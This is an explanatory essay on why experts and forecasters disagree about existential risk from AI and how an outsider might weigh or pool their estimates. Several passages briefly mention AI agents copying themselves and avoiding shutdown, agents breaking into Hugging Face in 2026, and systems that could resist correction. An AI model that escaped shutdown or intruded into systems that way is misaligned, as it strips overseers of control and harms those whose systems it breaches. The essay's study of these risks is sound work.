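In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that before debating, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worrier gave 25 percent. Afterwards, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. To reach the worriers' estimate, a sceptic would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 before the debate and 208 after it. The debate itself contributed little to this small change. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

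The two sides looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theory but said they would respond to a demonstration, while several more years of progress without one would reassure the worriers. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5 percent, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

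One reason for such small numbers is that nobody can expect in advance to change their mind in a particular direction. In an example from the report, a sceptic who starts at 1 percent finds a question with a 20 percent chance of a worrying answer. That answer would raise her estimate to 3.37 percent, and the other would lower it to 0.41 percent:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

If the average came to more than 1 percent, she should already have raised her estimate. So one answer to a question can change her estimate a great deal, even though she should expect no change on average. The two sides also largely differed on which questions mattered most. Worriers wanted to know about progress on alignment, while sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways.

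The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 came closer to what the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023. But breaking into a company is different from surviving an attempt to shut the agents down. Nobody has published new estimates from the same 22 people.

### What they really disagreed about

The two sides agreed on far more than you would guess from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in almost all economically important kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median worrier gave 88 percent. Sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years at 30 percent, and worriers put it at 40 percent. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

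The worriers and sceptics disagreed mostly about speed. The median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among worriers and 2450 among sceptics. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, while worriers started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. Eight weeks of discussion did not solve this reference class problem. Worriers were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

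Rosenberg and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, and different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. But the researchers had chosen people who disagreed strongly and had held on to their opinions, who may be the least likely to converge. Undecided readers might have changed their views much more.

One of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible, since a trusted colleague who does so has probably learned something. It also means some of these experienced forecasters were waiting for one another, as in an information cascade.

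Several sceptics disliked the label. One said that for them "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to treat a 1 percent chance of losing most of humanity differently from a 25 percent chance. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent is about 1 in 830, and many of them called their own figures worryingly high.

### Did the participants know enough, or try hard enough?

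Some of the strongest criticism of the 2022 tournament came from its participants. In reader comments on Astral Codex Ten, one man said he wasn't a superforecaster, though he believed the institute had counted him as one. He recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, that most of it was barely better than ordinary internet argument, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. A biology expert admitted that he went along with everyone else's predictions on AI.

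Some readers thought the superforecasters were ill-informed about AI. But one participant found that most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with serious criticism of their views.

The effort required may also have affected who stayed. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. He suspected that the specialists who remained were unusually open to strange ideas, such as AI killing everyone. About 42 percent of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The tournament's specialists therefore do not represent the whole AI profession well, and their 3 percent estimate is not fully independent of the early AI-risk community's opinions.

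These complaints weaken the 2022 estimates, but they don't explain away the disagreement. The 2023 project fixed several of the faults, with fewer questions, more hours and better discussion. Its two sides still ended up further apart than the tournament's, because the institute had chosen them for their opposing views.

Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. People who see a percentage sign seem to think of numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a weaker effect among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and among specialists, who mostly had an opinion already. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could matter.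 If asking in odds lowered the specialists' estimates by a factor of a thousand, their 3 percent would become 0.003 percent. The tournament did not test whether the format changed its own participants' answers.

### Forecasters with higher numbers

Not every group of skilled forecasters gives low estimates. Samotsvety, a small team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, put the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100 at 25 percent, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The tournament's superforecasters had put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 2.13 percent.

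The two questions differ, because AI could take over without killing a tenth of humanity, but that difference would have to be very large to explain a gap of this size. The tournament had the advantage of more forecasters, recruiting 80 superforecasters when only 13 Samotsvety forecasters answered, and it paid for good explanations. Samotsvety's advantage was that its members had probably thought about AI for longer and probably knew more about the technology. They also had closer ties to people worried about AI. One member, Eli Lifland, later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

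One reader of the tournament's results noticed that Samotsvety, the Metaculus website and the forecaster Peter Wildeford had all performed strongly in Alexander's annual prediction contests, and that all three gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that three examples prove very little, especially when they come from the same circles. Still, they show that good forecasters disagree about the risk, so a sceptic can't cite good forecasters as a group for the view that it is tiny.

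### Asking the machines

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish forecasts by AI models in its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). AIRO uses four of the most capable models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. Every week, each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation, and the institute takes the median of their probabilities.

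At launch, AIRO put the chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity at 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are two to three times those from LEAP, the institute's panel of human experts. AIRO's forecasts imply that the annual risk peaks at roughly 0.3 percent between 2030 and 2050, then falls by half. The individual models' forecasts differed a good deal. For 2050, Opus 5's was 1.5 percent and GPT-6 Astra's was 7.5 percent.

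The case for listening to AI models is their record on ordinary questions. In July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark, and in September AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to humans. But even if a model forecasts as well as a superforecaster over a few months, nobody knows how far the skill of either extends. The models also share human forecasters' weakness at predicting AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September.

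Like the 241 models that Kauk polled, the four models are not independent of one another. They can also look up published forecasts, including LEAP's, before making their own.

AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI improved faster than expected. The models' estimate of the risk of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42 under a level of AI progress that they gave only a one in four chance of being exceeded. Conditional forecasts like this could be useful to policymakers, but they are harder to trust, because AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

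In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) doubts that a better estimate of P(doom) would help much. He recalls a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because the company had not considered that people would want that power in laptops and game consoles. He sees more promise in AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms, which start at about a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses. People can observe whether those harms happen, and the results may help in judging the larger risks. The shortest forecasts look six months ahead, and the first of them come due in March 2027.

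## How should an outsider weigh disagreeing judges against the arguments?

Someone who can't check the case for AI risk may want to rely on people who can, but those people disagree widely. Superforecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4 percent, while a group of worried specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent. An outsider has to decide how to choose between such judges or combine their estimates, and how much weight to give her own reading of the arguments.

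### What a novice can check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could reasonably trust one expert over another when they disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice might have: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other assessments of the experts' competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

The arguments are hard for a novice to use directly, because she usually can't tell whether the technical premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman took this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. He put much less trust in quick, smooth replies, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing the subject.

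Agreement is worth something only if it would have been less likely had the claim been false. Suppose two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H. A novice who already knows X's opinion learns something from Y's only if:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If one expert, Y, goes along with another, X, 40 percent of the time whether X is right or wrong, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right, even though Y usually doesn't go along. Y's agreement is evidence if Y ran a separate experiment, or heard X's reasons, looked for flaws that X had missed and found none. So a novice can't simply count the experts on each side. Goldman thought that a small group of reliable and independent experts could outweigh a larger group.

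He treated credentials as another form of agreement, because the people who award them certify that a candidate has mastered what they consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other researchers think its holder can build and test models. No comparable qualification exists for predicting what a machine more capable than people would do.

Goldman's evidence on interests was a comparison of published research on cancer drugs. Studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38 percent of the time, while studies funded by drug companies did so only 5 percent of the time. The companies may have funded studies of better drugs, but a gap that large is a good reason to check who funded a study.

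Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence, because a novice can often check a prediction she could never have made. Few people in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will see whether an astronomer was right. For AI risk, a novice can check only forecasts on related questions, such as AI's progress in mathematics. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on such questions was not clearly related to their estimates of the risk.

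Goldman called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, but accepts his premise that novices have little hope of settling a technical dispute themselves.

### When to trust an expert's hunch

Many estimates of AI risk are partly hunches, even when they are stated as precise numbers. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein examined when an expert's hunch deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuition misleads people, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both thought skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to provide reliable clues, and long practice with quick, clear feedback.

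Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could recognize life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, partly from signs the medical literature had not yet described. Experts who predict distant political events don't meet them. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, such experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible.

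Skill at one task may not extend to another, even within a profession. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and an analyst who can judge a company's prospects may not be able to tell whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein called this fractionated expertise. Professionals often can't tell where their skill ends, so their confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. People can also become very confident from flimsy, repetitive evidence if it is consistent.

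Nobody has had any practice with machines that could overpower humanity. By this test, a strong feeling that AI will kill everyone is as unreliable as a strong feeling that it will turn out fine. Explicit arguments are different because other people can check them for mistakes.

### Four groups of judges

Machine-learning researchers learn within days or weeks whether a new training method works, so they should have good intuitions about what current methods can do. But they get almost no feedback on how a technology changes the world over decades. When AI Impacts asked them about tasks and occupations separately, the two sets of forecasts differed by more than fifty years, and we would expect practised forecasters to be more consistent. Researchers also have a professional interest in believing that their work does good, and people who think the field is too dangerous may never enter it.

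Safety researchers know the arguments for catastrophe best, and they see how models misbehave in tests. But those tests are of today's systems, not systems that could resist correction. The researchers' careers also depend on the danger being real, and most of them chose the work because they already thought it was.

Generalist forecasters have the best measured records and usually have little to gain from either answer. But they practise mostly on short-range questions, and they underestimated recent progress in AI more than specialists did.

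Leaders of AI companies may see new models months before anyone else, but they also have the most money at stake. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, criticized Cal Newport for contrasting the odd subculture of AI safety with calmer figures such as Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Singal thought the oddness was irrelevant and pointed out that Huang has more reason than anyone to oppose a panic about AI. He also disclosed that he donates to effective altruism and knows people in it, so readers can allow for his interests too.

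A witness with a stake in the answer can still provide strong evidence when she says something that costs her money. Suppose the head of an AI company would reassure the public 95 percent of the time if AI were safe and 80 percent of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise warn them. Her reassurance would favour safety by 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, while her warning would favour danger by 20 to 5, or 4 to 1. If talk of danger attracts investors, as Newport suspects, she would give more false warnings, and the ratio for a warning would shrink.

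None of these groups is expert in the whole question, so an outsider can do better by asking each about the part it knows. Researchers are worth consulting on what AI will be able to do in the next few years, and safety researchers on whether anyone has found a reliable way to control it. Forecasters are better judges of how often governments and companies respond to a threat in time.

### Disagreement between equals

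Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning reach different conclusions. They call such people epistemic peers.

David Christensen imagined two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, who each work out how much every diner owes for a restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Neither has any reason to think that the other made the mistake, so Christensen concluded that both should become much less confident in their answers. He made an exception for absurd answers. If one friend says $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably assume that the first made a mistake.

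Adam Elga defended the general rule that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. If someone sides with herself in a hundred disagreements with a peer, she will conclude that she was right every time and must be the better judge, even though she hasn't checked any of the answers.

Thomas Kelly objected that this rule ignores the evidence the two people started with. For example, the evidence might support 20 percent confidence in a claim. One person reads it correctly, and her peer misreads it and says 80 percent. If they split the difference, both end up at 50 percent, and the correct reading gets no more weight than the mistaken one. Kelly thought that the original evidence should count along with the two opinions, so the person who read it correctly may be justified in moving less. He accepted that the opinions of many independent peers could outweigh one person's reading.

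Kelly is right that two people can be equally sincere without being equally justified. But a person who has misread the evidence feels as sure as one who has read it well, so Kelly's view gives neither of them much practical help. It is even less useful to a novice, who can't tell which of them read the evidence correctly. Until she learns more, her best guess is somewhere between their two conclusions.

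Elga also saw that his rule has little force when people disagree about many related questions. In his example, two friends disagree about abortion and about nearly every related moral and factual question. Each thinks the other is wrong about most of those questions, so neither has to accept the other as a peer. The sceptics and worriers who debated AI in 2023 disagreed about so many underlying questions that each side could likewise regard the other as a worse judge. An outsider with no firm opinion on those questions can't dismiss either side in this way, so she has more reason than either side to adopt an intermediate view.

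### How modest should one be?

Epistemic modesty is the view that people should move their judgements far towards those of equally or better qualified people. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis (2017) argued for an extreme version, in which a person should give her own conviction no more weight than any single peer's and should usually adopt the idealized consensus of experts.

Lewis argues mainly from symmetry. Adam and Beatrice are peers who have shared all their reasons, and Adam is 80 percent sure that a tree is an oak while Beatrice is 40 percent sure. A bystander who knows nothing about trees should say 60 percent. Adam and Beatrice know everything the bystander knows about their reliability, so Lewis thought they should say 60 percent too. If Adam then leans back towards 80 because the leaves look right to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they were already his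 reason for saying 80.

People often reply that the experts are biased. Lewis answered by asking, "How are you better?" Economists may have political biases, for example, but so do amateurs, and the economists still know more economics. Someone who believes she has an argument that the experts have missed can test it by showing it to them. If few of them change their minds, she should suspect that it is weaker than she thought.

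The best objection to Lewis is that somebody has to decide who the experts are, and that decision can require the judgement that modesty is supposed to replace. Lewis himself gave the example of the early 1940s, when most explosives specialists would have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. An outsider had to understand some of the physics to know that the physicists were the right people to ask. With AI, an outsider's estimate of the risk can change by a factor of ten or more depending on whether she chooses forecasters or safety researchers as the experts.

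Lewis suggested watching what happens when the groups talk to each other. If the explosives experts came to agree with the physicists, an outsider could too. That would have been a sensible test in 1943, but the forecasters and specialists who debated AI for months in 2022 and 2023 hardly changed their views. Lewis accepted that when a subject is this divided and nobody can tell which camp is better, modesty gives only "a counsel of despair", which is to have little confidence in any answer.

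Yudkowsky attacked modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*, which came out that same autumn. A reader on LessWrong, where Lewis posted as Thrasymachus, warned against assuming that the book was aimed only at this strong version. Yudkowsky complained that modest people put themselves in a very broad class, such as everyone who thinks their own reasoning is unusually good, and then ignore whatever distinguishes them from the rest of it. If a third of the moments when people believe they are awake occurred in dreams, that reasoning would have you give a 33 percent chance to being asleep now. But you have evidence that a dreamer lacks, and it would be foolish to ignore it just because dreamers also think they are awake.

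He also asked why a modest person may reject the existence of God when most people accept it. Lewis took the challenge seriously and put the probability that God exists at about 10 percent. He discounted the majority because most believers don't form their opinion independently, and he gave more weight to well-informed people, who are more often atheists.

Yudkowsky does defer, but to individuals who have earned it. He once spent about two months writing a lesson for LessWrong meetups on how to abandon a failing project. His colleague Anna Salamon had advised improvising one and seeing what happened. His lesson failed, and he concluded that she had judged the disagreement itself better than he had. He became more hesitant to overrule her.

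Yudkowsky is right that people should use everything they know about their own reliability, but his argument is weak where it assumes they can tell which of their distinguishing features make them more reliable. People know from experience that being awake greatly improves what they can observe, but nobody has shown that knowing Bayes' rule gives a similar advantage in disputes with experts. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for being right against the consensus, and judged that their bold claims were right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not. If contrarian claims are generally right 5 percent of the time and a talented contrarian's are right 30 percent of the time, that contrarian's support is a good reason to investigate a claim but not to believe it.

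In *Living in an inadequate world*, another chapter of his book, Yudkowsky warns that a careless reasoner will always find some excuse to dismiss the experts, even physicists on the Higgs boson. One reader suggested that he test his approach by entering a forecasting tournament, where a combined forecast usually beats nearly every individual forecaster.

Modesty is most convincing where experts have largely settled a question. They haven't settled AI risk, so modesty mainly rules out certainty. The typical researcher puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment far above zero but far below Yudkowsky's estimate, and a modest outsider would need a good reason to go to either extreme.

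### There is more than one average

An outsider who decides to combine the judges still has to choose a formula. For estimates of 0.4 percent and 25 percent, the arithmetic mean is:

(0.4% + 25%) / 2 = 12.7%

The geometric mean of the odds is much lower. The two estimates correspond to odds of about 0.0040 and 0.333, so:

√(0.0040 × 0.333) ≈ 0.037, or a probability of about 3.5%

The arithmetic mean suits judges for the same reason it suited reference classes. If one judge is right and the outsider can't tell which, there is an even chance that the risk is 25 percent, and this alone adds 12.5 percentage points to the average. The geometric mean makes more sense if the judges all interpret the same evidence imperfectly and each tends to be wrong by some factor, as often too high as too low. It treats a move from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as about as large as a move from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10.

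The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the outsider averages before or after news that multiplies both judges' odds by the same factor. If the news multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 4, she gets about 13 percent either way. With the arithmetic mean, she gets 37 percent if she averages first and 29 percent if the judges update first.

Neither formula is right if the judges started from the same prior and then gathered separate evidence. In that case the outsider should combine their evidence, not average their conclusions:

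pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂) / prior odds

If two judges each move from 10 to 25 percent on separate evidence, each judge's evidence has tripled the odds (a likelihood ratio of 3). The combined evidence justifies 50 percent, which is higher than either estimate. This is why forecasters sometimes "extremize" a group's average by pushing it further from the starting point.

This formula combines the estimates of 0.4 and 25 percent into 11.7 percent if the shared prior was 1 percent, but only 1.2 percent if it was 10 percent. A higher prior lowers the answer because the optimist must then have found much stronger evidence of safety to reach 0.4 percent. But the sceptics and worriers started from different priors and read many of the same arguments, so the formula fits their dispute poorly.

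All these methods can go wrong if judges share their errors. Suppose nine people say 25 percent and one says 0.4 percent. If the nine took their figure from the same source, they should count as one judge. The table shows how much difference this makes.

| Method | The nine count as one judge | The nine count separately |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.7% | 22.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.5% | 17.6% |

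Most groups are neither fully independent nor exact copies. If *n* judges are equally reliable and every pair of them has errors with a correlation of *ρ*, their average is about as accurate as that of this many independent judges:

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.5, ten judges provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand provide slightly less than two would. Nobody has measured this correlation for estimates of AI risk, but it must be fairly high within a close-knit community. An outsider would therefore learn more from one competent judge with a different background than from another hundred members of the community.

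The arithmetic mean seems the better choice for the original pair of estimates, because the sceptics and worriers disagree about how the world works and their estimates don't look like noisy measurements of the same quantity. But the resulting 12.7 percent reflects the outsider's uncertainty about who is right, and neither side believes that figure.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

People who have read a persuasive argument often adopt its conclusion at full strength, forgetting that the argument may contain an error. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a formula for correcting this in 2010, in a paper called *Probing the Improbable*. If *A* stands for the argument being sound and *X* for the catastrophe, then:

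P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument implies a 90 percent risk, the reader gives a 30 percent chance that it is sound, and she would otherwise put the risk at 1 percent:

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.277, or about 28 percent

The estimated risk falls well below 90 percent but stays far above 1 percent, so someone who thinks the case for doom is probably wrong still can't justify ignoring it. The estimate depends mainly on how much she trusts the argument. If her trust is 10 percent, the estimate falls to about 10 percent. If she keeps her trust at 30 percent but puts the risk at 10 percent if the argument is wrong, the estimate rises only to 34 percent.

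Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg were mostly concerned with arguments that a danger is tiny, such as the physics showing that the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth. A proof might show that an experiment has a one in a billion chance of causing a disaster. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the proof is flawed, and the risk in that case is also one in a thousand, the total risk is about one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Such a mistake occurred in 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo released about two and a half times the expected energy because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

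Optimists about AI should make the same correction. A philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog estimated the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from misaligned AI at 2.6 percent by multiplying the probabilities of five steps. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the blogger was more confident than the average expert and much more confident than several people he respects, including Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland. If the blogger were 70 percent sure of his calculation, and thought the risk would be 10 percent if it were wrong, his estimate would rise to 4.8 percent.

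Harms applied a similar standard to his own side. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book the blogger was reviewing, argues that superintelligence built with modern methods would kill everyone, and Harms agrees. Yet he thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares has made an error, because no single book on such a controversial subject should leave anyone extremely confident. He says their pessimism comes from years of looking for solutions and finding none. An outsider can't inspect those years of work, and she knows that others who searched are more hopeful.

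The formula doesn't supply the 30 percent, so a reader has to estimate it. She could begin with how often arguments that seemed equally convincing have failed, then adjust for whether competent critics have examined this one and what they found. A flaw in the argument may also mean that the true risk is higher, rather than lower, than the argument implied.

### Keeping impressions separate

An independent impression is what someone would believe from the evidence and arguments alone, setting aside what other people think. Their final judgement also takes those opinions into account. Lewis called these credence "by my lights" and credence "all things considered", and he wanted people to keep both.

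If people report only their final judgements, others will count some opinions more than once. Suppose Adam's impression is 80 percent, while Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40 percent. The average of their impressions is 53 percent. But if Beatrice has moved halfway toward Adam's view and reports 60 percent, anyone who averages the three reported figures gets 60 percent, because Beatrice's figure already includes Adam's opinion.

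Deference can make a whole group's estimate less accurate. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated a crowd guessing the weight of a cow, in which each person announces a mixture of their own observation and the average of earlier guesses. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. The commenter had not published the simulation, but the effect follows from the arithmetic. After a hundred guesses with no deference, the average is typically off by a tenth as much as one person's observation. If everyone after the first person mixes 10 percent of their own observation with 90 percent of the crowd's average, the average is typically off by about two thirds as much as one person's observation.

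The members of the crowd could avoid this by announcing their own observations first and then adopting the average. Everyone could then be modest without depriving the group of information. This also makes deference easier to defend in settings such as juries. Marc-Kevin Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that people with limited abilities who work together may be modest about their own standards. Lewis quoted the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own theories in public but says that a dictator should follow the consensus, even if the dictator is Sumner. Lewis admitted that this may be hard to practice, since people who spend their lives on an unpopular idea may need to be overconfident in it.

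Keeping the two apart also helps an outsider who reads the arguments and then consults the experts. Suppose she is 60 percent confident in an argument that the risk is 90 percent, and would otherwise put the risk at 1 percent. Her independent impression is then about 54 percent. She then learns that good forecasters put the risk at 0.4 percent. She could average their figure with hers, which gives 27 percent. Or she could let their doubts lower her confidence in the argument from 60 to 30 percent, which gives 28 percent. But if she lowers her confidence and then averages the result with their 0.4 percent, she counts the same forecasters twice and ends up at 14 percent.
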